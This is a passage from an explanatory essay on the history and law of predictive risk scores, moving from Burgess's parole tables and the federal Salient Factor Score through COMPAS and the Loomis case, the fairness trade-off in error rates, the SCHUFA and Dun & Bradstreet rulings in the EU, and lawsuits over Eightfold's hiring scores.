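| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

These groups add up to 1,000 men, so the table probably covers only one of the three prisons.

One of the 21 facts was the prisoner's "social type", which could be hobo, ne'er-do-well, mean citizen, drunkard, gangster, recent immigrant or farm boy, among others. Somebody had to read a man's file and decide whether he was a ne'er-do-well, much as Tappan's correspondents decided whether a trader was industrious. That opinion then counted toward the total in the same way as his age.

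*Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* argues that such tables grew out of a belief that crime comes from inborn defects in certain classes of people. Burgess's list is mixed evidence for this. He counted the nationality of a man's father, which fits the argument, but also the size of the man's community and his type of residence, the sort of circumstances that eugenicists played down.

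The table would not have prevented many mistakes. About 285 of the 1,000 men broke parole, so a board that expected every man to succeed would have been wrong 285 times. Suppose the board had instead expected failure from the 110 men with six points or fewer. Of these, 76 did fail, so the board would have been wrong about 34 of them and would have missed the other 209 violators. That makes 243 mistakes, 15 per cent fewer than without the table. In 1949 Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan made this kind of calculation for 22 published tables and found an average reduction of 16 per cent. According to Schuessler, the reduction was small because most prisoners fell in the middle of the tables, where the violation rate was close to the average.

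Counting mistakes understates the table's usefulness, because a board can use the table to choose whom to release first. A board that could parole only 299 men could choose those in the top three rows and expect about 12 violations, compared with about 85 if it chose at random.

Burgess had calculated these rates from the same men he used to set the points, so some of the pattern may have been due to chance. In the 1930s, Barkev Sanders checked for this by making a similar table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934 and applying it to 2,838 men released in the next six months. In the first group the violation rate changed steadily with the score, but in the second it rose and fell erratically.

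An Illinois table of 1938, made from 9,000 cases, failed in a different way. Michael Hakeem applied it to 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found that they broke parole consistently less often than it predicted. Ohlin confirmed the problem with 8,013 later cases. He also found that the men who broke parole in their first year were a fairly constant share of those who did so over five years, so Illinois could correct its table every year without waiting for five-year results. In the mid-1950s Illinois was still the only state that kept such tables up to date and used them in choosing whom to parole.

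### The Salient Factor Score

The federal parole board took up prediction in the 1970s, partly to defend itself against critics who said that boards with unlimited discretion treated similar prisoners differently. Peter Hoffman, the board's research director, conceded in *Federal Parole Guidelines* (1975) that unguided discretion could produce "arbitrary and capricious decision-making". In October 1972 the board began a pilot project with explicit guidelines, written reasons for each decision and a way to appeal.

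The guidelines used the board's Salient Factor Score. Hoffman and Beck (1974), in *Parole Decision-Making*, describe it as an "experience table", the term that Burgess's successors had used. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* explains that researchers built the score from the records of federal prisoners released in 1970 and then tested it on two other samples released that year. The score passed this test, which Burgess had not tried on his own table, but the researchers did not apply Sanders's harder test on men released later.

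The original score gave a prisoner up to 11 points based on nine facts. Most concerned his criminal record, but he could also gain a point for having finished high school, having held a job, or planning to live with his wife or children. By 1981 the board had revised the score three times and had generally removed the facts about schooling, work and family, so leaving school early no longer lowered a prisoner's score.

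Beck and Hoffman, in *Reliability in Guideline Application*, describe a grid that combined the score with the severity of the offence to give a customary range of months in prison. In an invented example, two men commit the same moderately serious fraud. The one with the best score serves 12 to 16 months, and the one with the worst serves 24 to 30. Officials could go outside the range, but they had to explain why in writing.

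Those explanations gave prisoners specific reasons that they could dispute. In *Brach v. Nelson* (1979), the parole commission had held a man beyond his range because he was on parole when he committed his offence and had committed similar offences before. He objected that his score had already counted both facts. He could make this argument only because he knew what the score counted and why the commission had departed from the grid, whereas a prisoner before the Minnesota board of 1911 could not have found out that it had counted something twice.

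Congress later abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onwards and had judges follow sentencing guidelines instead.

### Formulas against experts

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe Burgess's study contains the earliest test of a formula against human forecasters. Prison psychiatrists had judged the same men's chances on parole, and *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, by Pollock, quotes the results for two of them. Their predictions of success were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the points total. Their predictions of failure were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the points total. A rule that predicts failure for everyone with six points or fewer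 gives the same figures for the points total. The psychiatrists also classed an unknown number of men as "doubtful", whereas the points total produced a prediction for every man.

The comparison is a little unfair to the psychiatrists because Burgess already knew the outcomes of the men he used to set the points. Grove and Meehl think this hardly matters, since experts chose the factors in advance and nobody adjusted the weights. But according to Schuessler, Burgess awarded each point by looking at the men's own violation rates. Luck probably helped the total only slightly, because each fact counted for one point and there were so many men.

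In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected all the comparisons he could find of experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. There were between 16 and 20, depending on how strictly one counted, and they covered success in training, reoffending and recovery from severe mental illness. The formula did about as well as the expert or better in all but one. A later critic found a statistical error in that one and concluded that it should have counted as a tie.

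*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, later reviewed 136 studies that compared formulas with experts in predicting human behaviour and health. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, they were about equal in another 64, and the expert was clearly more accurate in eight. A clear difference was one about as large as being right 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. In most studies the expert had all the formula's information and more, and neither experience nor years of training made much difference.

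One study in Meehl's book suggests that experts predict badly because they combine information poorly, even when they observe it well. Skilled judges read the same interviews and rated features of each case. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted the outcome fairly well, even for new cases. When the judges themselves predicted the outcome from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one another. If this is generally true, lenders and parole boards had reason to use a trained investigator's observations but not his overall verdict.

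Half of the 136 studies were ties, so they show that formulas seldom do worse than experts, not that they usually do better. That is still a strong argument for formulas, which cost less. But every study fixed the outcome in advance and compared how accurately formulas and experts predicted it. Minnesota's rules also required the parole board to consider the circumstances of the crime and the effect of a release on the administration of justice, and a prediction of reoffending covers neither. An average hit rate also doesn't show who is harmed by the errors, or whether a prisoner can get one corrected.

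### Judges who overrule the algorithm

One compromise is to give an expert the formula's prediction and let them depart from it. Meehl's book describes an early trial of this, in which fourteen college counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula alone, though poor forecasters did better when they had it.

The best recent evidence comes from bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges see a risk score and a recommendation but may ignore both. By law the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. Their decisions are easier to evaluate than a parole board's because they have a single, measurable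 aim.

Judges differ in how many people they are willing to release, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 miss court or commit a new offence. The researchers wanted to know how many would have done so if the judge had released the 70 with the lowest scores. The records don't show this directly, because the judge kept some of those 70 in jail, where they could not miss court. Durand had the same problem with applicants who never got a loan. But the city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and other judges had released people with similar scores, so the researchers used those people's conduct to estimate what the jailed ones would have done.

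"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. On average the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done at least as well by deciding at random. The remaining 10 per cent, who did better than the algorithm, were no more experienced than their colleagues but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey they said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges put more weight on factors such as race. The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release was arrested for a violent crime.

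These results rely heavily on the estimates for people the judges jailed. Without the random assignment, the data would be consistent with any share of underperforming judges from none to 98 per cent. It is reassuring that the researchers got similar answers from several estimation methods. There is little comparable evidence on credit managers who overruled a scorecard.

A recommendation can also change a judge's incentives. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases with and without recommendations to the bail judge. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides*, an article on research into bail decisions, that judges changed their decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation risks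 less blame if the defendant reoffends.

Elections seem to have the opposite effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election much more often followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. In both cases the recommendation let a judge share responsibility for the decision.

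### Eric Loomis and the secret formula

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe designed to help prison and probation departments choose supervision and treatment. It rates a person from one to ten on the risk of misconduct before trial, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending. The scores are based on the person's criminal file and an interview. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS across the state in 2012, and some judges there began to see the scores before sentencing.

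Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His COMPAS scores were high on all three scales. The report to the judge included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation anyway, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk tools, which together suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis asked for a new sentence, and in July 2016 the state's supreme court decided *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*.

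He first argued that he could not find out how the formula weighed his answers, because Northpointe treated it as a trade secret. The court replied that he had received the same report as the judge, including 21 questions with their answers, and could check that it listed the right number of arrests (12) and returns to custody. It added that he could argue that other facts made the scores wrong.

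This is roughly the right that the Fair Credit Reporting Act gave borrowers in 1970, and it has the same gap. If the report had listed two arrests too many, Loomis could have proved the error but not that it had raised his score. If the company had made a mistake in the calculation, as Equifax did in 2022, he would have found nothing to correct. Fair Isaac had a practical reason for hiding its points, because applicants might have changed their answers, but a defendant cannot change how many times he has already been arrested. Northpointe's interest in secrecy was commercial. The federal parole commission, by contrast, had let prisoners see what its score counted, as Brach's case shows.

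Loomis also claimed a right to a sentence based on his own conduct, and said his COMPAS score was based on what other people had done. The court largely accepted this description of COMPAS. Northpointe's own guide says that risk assessment predicts the behaviour of groups, and the corrections department warned that a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest could score medium or high for violence without ever having been violent. But the court held that a judge may consider the score as long as it does not determine the sentence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about one case in ten, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

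His third argument was that the score used his sex. The court answered that men reoffend more often than women, so a score that ignored sex would be inaccurate for both. By contrast, the law bars credit scorecards from using sex, even if it predicts repayment.

The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis lost. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for a sentence. It also required every report to carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies have found they rate minority offenders as riskier than they should, that nobody has tested them on Wisconsin's population, and that the company did not develop them for sentencing.

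Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it.

The rule that judges may consider a score but must not let it determine the sentence is hard to apply. In most cases a score will not change the outcome, but when it tips a judge from probation to prison, it has determined the sentence, whatever other reasons he gives. The same difficulty arose in the 1970s, when lenders asked Congress to ban only decisions based "solely" on race. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who expected that a high score would still make a lenient sentence much less likely.

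### Why the errors cannot all be equal

The court's warning about minority offenders reflected a recent dispute. ProPublica journalists had analysed the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants were far more likely than white ones to get a high-risk label and then not reoffend, and white defendants were more likely to get a low-risk label and then reoffend. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that the scores were fair because a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

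Both sides could be right about the numbers. In this invented example, a tool flags people as high risk in two groups of 1,200. In both groups 60 per cent of the people it flags go on to reoffend, and in both it misses 35 per cent of those who reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend, which is half of the first group and 30 per cent of the second:

| | First group | Second group |
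|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Reoffend, and the tool missed them | 210 (35%) | 126 (35%) |
| Reoffend, and the tool flagged them | 390 | 234 |
| All the people flagged | 650 | 390 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 260 | 156 |
| All who do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| **False alarms among those who do not reoffend** | **43%** | **19%** |

A law-abiding member of the first group is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label, although the tool is equally reliable for both groups by the other two measures. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general rule in a 2017 paper. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders the tool misses, then

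false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For the first group this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or 0.43. For the second it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.65, or 0.19, and the difference comes only from *p*. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that makes mistakes and correctly flags anyone cannot have the same values for both groups on all three measures.

A state could require the same false alarm rate across groups. To lower the first group's rate to 19 per cent while 60 per cent of flagged people still reoffended, it would have to flag so few people that it missed about 433 of the group's 600 reoffenders instead of 210. Or it could let a flag indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group, which Northpointe said a fair score must not do.

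The same arithmetic applies to a parole board or a judge with no score, because they also sort people into those they trust and those they don't. Replacing COMPAS with human judgment would make the conflict harder to see but would not remove it. The arithmetic doesn't excuse every gap, however large, because a more accurate tool would have a smaller one. If 90 per cent of the people the tool flagged reoffended and it missed only 10 per cent of reoffenders, the false-alarm rates would fall to 10 and 4 per cent.

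The formula also takes the reoffending rates as given, and the records contain only the offences that police detect. Suppose that 60 per cent of both groups commit new crimes, but the police catch five in six reoffenders in the first group and half in the second. The records will then show rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and the formula will treat the gap as a difference in reoffending, though it comes entirely from policing.

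The choice between the measures depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a place in a drug programme, which is closer to what COMPAS was for, and the state may then care most about the people the tool misses. If it leads to a longer sentence, the 260 law-abiding people in the first group have by far the stronger complaint.

### Harcourt's objection to prediction

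Bernard Harcourt, a law professor, argues in *Against Prediction* (2007) that the police and courts should generally not use statistical prediction, even if it is accurate. He traces the practice to Burgess's generation, who wanted to fit punishment to the individual and looked for facts that would show who was likely to reoffend. By his account, the use of group data that Loomis complained about began as an attempt to give prisoners the individual treatment Loomis wanted.

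Harcourt argues that prediction distorts the data it relies on. Suppose that one group contains 300 of a city's 1,000 offenders, and the police, expecting more crime there, catch 20 per cent of its offenders but only 10 per cent of the others. They arrest 60 people from the first group and 70 from the rest, so the group accounts for 30 per cent of the offenders but 46 per cent of the arrests. If the police then use those arrests to decide where to look next year, its share will rise again. Harcourt calls this a ratchet. Arrests also count toward individual scores, as Loomis's twelve arrests did.

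Harcourt also argues that targeting can increase crime. People in the targeted group may have few other ways to earn a living and so barely change their behaviour, while everyone else notices that the police are looking elsewhere. If the first group commits 10 fewer crimes and the others commit 30 more, total crime rises by 20, even though the police predicted correctly. His last objection is moral. He thinks people who get used to prediction start to believe that a risky person deserves more punishment, when punishment should depend on what someone did.

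The argument about rising crime shows only that targeting could backfire, because it depends on how strongly each group reacts to the threat of arrest, which nobody knows well. It also applies more to policing than to parole, where the board is deciding about people already in prison. The ratchet argument is harder to dismiss, because a score built on arrests inherits any bias in who gets arrested, and testing it against later arrests will not reveal that bias. Evidence about accuracy cannot refute Harcourt's moral point, just as it could not refute Arthur Flemming's about older borrowers.

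But punishing people only for the offence would also harm some prisoners. A board that refused to predict would have no reason to release the 208 men in the top two rows of Burgess's table any sooner than the rest, though only about four of them broke parole.

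## SCHUFA and the right to contest a score in Europe

Eric Loomis never learned how COMPAS weighed his answers, because its maker called the formula a trade secret and the Wisconsin court accepted that. European credit bureaus also claimed trade secrecy when people asked about their scores, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, gave them much less protection in rulings from 2023 and 2025. Both rulings interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

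### What SCHUFA sells

SCHUFA, a private company, is Germany's best-known credit bureau. It began in Berlin in 1927, when sellers of electrical appliances wanted to share records on people who paid by instalment. It now holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations.

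Banks consult SCHUFA when someone applies for a loan or opens a current account, and telephone companies do so before signing a mobile contract. Landlords often expect a report too. People looking for a flat often have to buy it themselves (Schaaf 2026, *Schufa*).

Until 2026, the score that people saw was a percentage. Blasek (2025) gives an example of 99.62 per cent, which implies that about 38 in 10,000 similar people would fail to pay. Companies received different scores, calculated for their industry. In the same example, banks saw 9955 and online and mail-order shops saw 9988.

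The German federal government defended the system in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026), an answer to questions from the Left Party. It argued that companies' demand for scores shows that they consider the scores suitable. The same argument would have supported Dun's rating books. The government also said it had no information on how many entries in the bureaus' files are wrong.

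### A refused loan and two companies

The 2023 ruling concerns a woman whom the court calls OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described in broad terms how it calculated scores. It refused to disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

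In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, the state where SCHUFA is based. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She challenged the decision in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA's argument about its customers was correct.

The question mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A person who faces such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the score was only preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA had none of these obligations to OQ. The lender might have them, but it could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

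The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) closed this gap. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding about a contract. The judges reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability and that SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The effect on the applicant was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22.

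The ruling made the firm that understands how the score works responsible for it. It also put SCHUFA's business in some doubt, because Article 22 forbids automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them and includes safeguards. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law met the last condition, since it regulated how companies used scores but not how bureaus produced them.

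Whether the ruling applies still depends on how much the lender relies on the score. A bank that gives it modest weight beside income and savings may fall outside the ruling, and an applicant cannot see how much weight the bank gave it. The Wisconsin court drew a similar line when it let judges consider COMPAS as long as it did not determine the sentence. In Europe, however, a score that does determine the outcome brings duties for the company that made it.

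### What an explanation has to contain

The second ruling involved an Austrian firm that now belongs to Dun & Bradstreet, the successor to Lewis Tappan's Mercantile Agency. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the firm's automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the firm claimed trade secrecy.

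Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to CK made little sense. The firm said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and its information suggested that her credit standing was very good. In October 2019 a federal court found that the firm had broken the GDPR. The firm supplied nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK went to court again, and an expert advised the judges that she should receive her data, the formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers earned the same value.

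The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gave people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let them understand which of their data the firm used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the firm must give an explanation even if the calculation is difficult. The right exists so that people can understand the reasons for a decision and contest it.

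The applicant at the Example Bank, who scored 169 when she needed 180, is a simple test. She had a bad entry at the credit bureau and a loan from a finance company. Here are three replies the bank might send her:

| Reply | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|
| "We assessed your data by a recognised statistical method and gave them equal weight." | No. She cannot tell which facts counted or how. |
| The equation from which the bank derived its points, with a coefficient for every possible answer | No. It is complete, but few applicants could follow it. |
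| A list of the eight facts used, and the statement that she would have scored 198 without the bad entry or 191 without the loan | Probably. She knows what counted and what would have changed the result. |

The Court itself suggested the third kind of reply, saying that a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, calls such explanations counterfactual. This one would give her more information than American reason codes do.

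The third reply is harder to write when one company makes the score and another uses it. SCHUFA can calculate what a person's score would have been without an existing loan, but the bank sets the cut-off and doesn't know how the score would have changed. OQ would need answers from both to learn whether paying off a loan would have got her the one she applied for. The Court's rulings entitle her only to SCHUFA's answer.

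A true counterfactual can also fail to help an applicant get approved. Górski gives the example of an applicant told that the bank would have approved anyone aged 50 or younger. The applicant cannot become younger, though the answer may provide grounds for a discrimination claim. Górski wants lenders to justify refusals by legal and social standards as well as describe the calculation, and warns that technical explanations may formally comply with the rules without helping anyone. Noel Capon made a similar demand in 1982. In both cases, lenders could easily invent a justification, so it is useful only if the applicant also knows what the calculation did.

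The Court ruled that a firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation and decides how much the person may see. The ruling set aside an Austrian rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. Under this procedure, Northpointe would have had to show its formula to the Wisconsin justices.

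This process is slow. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in her favour and the CJEU's ruling. The dispute was over a contract that would have cost her €120 a year.

### Germany's courts and the new law

After 2023, German courts disagreed about what SCHUFA owed people. In LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a regional court in Bavaria held that a credit bureau must explain which data affected a score and how much weight they carried, and that it could not refuse on grounds of trade secrecy. Another claimant, who sought at least €5,000 in damages, lost at first instance because the court found that producing his scores did not breach Article 22. OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025) concerns his appeal.

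The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on four similar cases on 21 October 2026. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, explains that in 2023 SCHUFA had told the four claimants their scores, their rating levels and the types of data it used. An appeal court in Dresden had ordered it to provide more information. The federal judges overturned those orders and sent the cases back, because SCHUFA has to explain a score only if it was decisive for something that matters, such as a refused contract.

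The claimant has to prove this, but the judges made it fairly easy. If SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company soon afterwards made an adverse decision, the court presumes that the score was decisive. Nicolas's headline calls the ruling a win for the data collectors, which is true of the outcome but understates the value of the presumption to applicants, who would otherwise have had to prove how a bank reached its decision. The judges also held that the 2023 letters would not be a sufficient explanation for anyone entitled to one.

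The presumption may not help someone who buys her own SCHUFA report and gives it to a prospective landlord, because SCHUFA has not sent the landlord the score. The Dresden court will also have to decide how much detail an explanation needs.

On 17 April 2026 the Bundestag supplied the legal basis that the 2023 ruling seemed to require, passing a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act with its reform of consumer credit law. A bill in the previous parliament had proposed an earlier version of the section. According to the government, the section regulates which kinds of data a score may use and what people are entitled to know. Schaaf reports that since 20 November 2026 SCHUFA has had to disclose the factors that most influence its score.

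The old section 31 let bureaus use a person's address as long as they also used other data and told the person beforehand. A draft of the new section banned address data without exception, and Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, objected. The use of this kind of information led American senators to hold hearings on credit card redlining in the 1970s.

Section 31 also gave unusual protection to people who disputed a debt. An unpaid bill could count against someone only under certain conditions, such as a court having confirmed the debt or the debtor having acknowledged it. Otherwise, the creditor generally had to send two written reminders and warn the debtor that a credit bureau might take the debt into account, and the debtor must not have contested it. Someone who disputed a shop's invoice could therefore usually keep it out of the score until the shop won in court.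 In America, a disputed debt normally stays on file if the lender confirms it.

### Twelve criteria, and other scores

SCHUFA replaced its main score in March 2026. mobiFlip's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the new score uses twelve criteria instead of about 100, and that people are supposed to be able to follow the calculation. It runs from 100 to 999, and people can see it for free after registering, according to Particle.news' *Schufa to Launch Simpler, Transparent Credit Score*. The design resembles a Fair Isaac scorecard of the 1960s, which also had ten or twelve questions, but Fair Isaac told its customers to keep the points secret.

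The change supports an old finding that simple scorecards can predict nearly as well as complex ones. SCHUFA must believe that twelve facts predict nearly as well as 100. If it is right, most of the complexity it had protected as a trade secret did little to improve its predictions. But any new set of weights raises some people's scores and lowers others', and the Left Party complained that ratings could change even though people were paying their bills as before.

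In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that SCHUFA still sells other scores besides the new one, some of them more complex, including one for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request and that SCHUFA rejects the criticism that it lacks transparency. *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), in the trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin, describes the discovery as undermining the company's promise of transparency.

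The criticism is fair if a lender relies on a score that the applicant cannot see. A mortgage applicant might study her twelve criteria, find nothing wrong and still be refused because of a different calculation. CK was in this position, and the CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the assessment it had actually used. On that reasoning, SCHUFA would have to explain the mortgage score whenever a bank draws strongly on it, even if the public score is clear.

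### Asking a person to look again

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 adds a right to human review, since an explanation alone does not change a decision. Applicants whose creditworthiness is assessed with automated processing can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give their own point of view, and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. German lenders have had to follow the new credit rules since 20 November 2026, according to Omlor's *Problemschwerpunkte des reformierten Verbraucherdarlehensrechts*. The directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a person's finances.

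European borrowers who are refused credit can ask for a second decision even when the entries in their credit record are accurate, though the reviewer may reach the same answer. In the United States, borrowers can have wrong entries corrected, but nobody has to reconsider a refusal based on accurate ones.

If Ellen Marsh applied to a German store for credit today, she could tell the reviewer that she once paid late because she was ill. The reviewer would have to consider her explanation, but wouldn't have to believe it or think it matters.

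Lenders' records could show how many refusals such reviews reversed and how the resulting loans turned out. The German right is too new to have produced much of a record. Some people have spent years in court over a score, but litigants are a small and unusually determined group, and most of these cases were about explanations, not second decisions.

Bank employees may behave like the American bail judges who followed recommendations partly to avoid blame. If an employee reverses a refusal and the borrower defaults, the default will look like the employee's mistake, but upholding a wrongful refusal will have no consequences for the employee. Reviewers who see only the score and the file will therefore probably confirm most refusals. They have a better reason to depart from the score when the applicant supplies a fact that the score left out, as Marsh would. A bank could improve applicants'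 chances by checking how loans approved on review perform, instead of blaming the reviewer for each default.

The directive covers credit, so it would not have helped CK with her phone contract, and it does not help people whom a landlord turns down. They must rely on the GDPR, which also provides for human intervention in many decisions, but only those based solely on automated processing.

### The AI Act

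The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, check data quality, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Lenders will have to assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and tell applicants that they are using it. The Act also bans some forms of social scoring that penalise people in one part of life for unrelated conduct in another.

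Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. Górski points out that it applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so for loans the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. The Act therefore affects credit mainly through the duties it places on companies before any applicant complains. These duties matter for faults that no single applicant could find, such as Equifax's coding error of 2022.

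Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for credit scoring.

It is also unclear which scores the Act will cover. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, and it is not meant to cover simple rules written by people. A table of twelve criteria with statistically estimated points is a borderline case, while a more complex mortgage score is more likely to be covered.

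## The Eightfold and Workday lawsuits over AI scores for job applicants

Since the SCHUFA ruling of 2023, a European company that produces a score can owe the person scored an explanation even when another company makes the decision. Rejected job applicants in the United States are asking judges to hold the sellers of hiring software responsible in a similar way. Two of them are suing Eightfold AI, alleging that it scored people without their knowledge. Another group is suing Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, because they believe its tools screen out older, Black, female and disabled applicants.

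### What Eightfold's software gives an employer

Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager with more than ten years' experience, applied to Microsoft in July 2025 for a job managing responsible AI programmes and received an automated rejection two days later. Erin Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years in product and project management, applied to PayPal for two senior jobs that December and got no interview. Bhaumik and Kistler sued Eightfold on 20 January 2026. Outten & Golden's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* sets out what their lawyers believe happened to the applications.

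Both women applied through web pages connected to Eightfold. Their lawyers allege that the company combines each résumé with other information, including professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, blogs and publications, and the employer's own records. They also allege that it collects social media profiles, location data and records of online activity, though they don't yet have proof that it did so for these two applicants. They rely partly on Eightfold's privacy policy, under which the company may draw inferences about a person's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes".

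An Eightfold engineer has described how the software turns this material into a score. A language model first converts the job description and the résumé into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software can then detect that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer may do much the same work. Next it estimates how many of the required skills the applicant has, which job titles she is likely to hold in future, how closely she resembles people who have done the job well, and how likely she is to join a company of this kind. A statistical model uses tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate with a job to combine the results into a prediction. The employer receives a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and a ranked list of applicants.

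Fair Isaac also fitted its scorecards to past cases, but its outcomes were debts that people had or had not paid. The outcomes in Eightfold's marketing are interviews, offers and hires, which are employers' decisions. A model trained on them learns whom employers chose, much as Fannie Mae's early software learned to copy underwriters. Suppose recruiters used to interview 30 of every 100 applicants with unbroken careers, but only 15 of every 100 with the same skills and a gap in employment. The model would learn to give applicants with gaps lower scores, whether or not they would have done the job worse. Eightfold says its software ranks candidates by "likelihood of success", which is more than a record of interviews and hires can support. The comparison with high-performing employees adds some evidence of how people worked out, but only for people who had been hired.

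According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, the software also labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads the application. A correspondent of Dun's Mercantile Agency could have used either term, but he had at least heard about the merchant from his neighbours, while the software infers its labels from data. Dun sold its descriptions of traders and its ratings as separate products, whereas Eightfold's customers get a description and a number together. A recruiter who sees 4.5 beside "team player" may take each as confirming the other, although the same software produced both, probably from much the same information.

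### Whether the score is a consumer report

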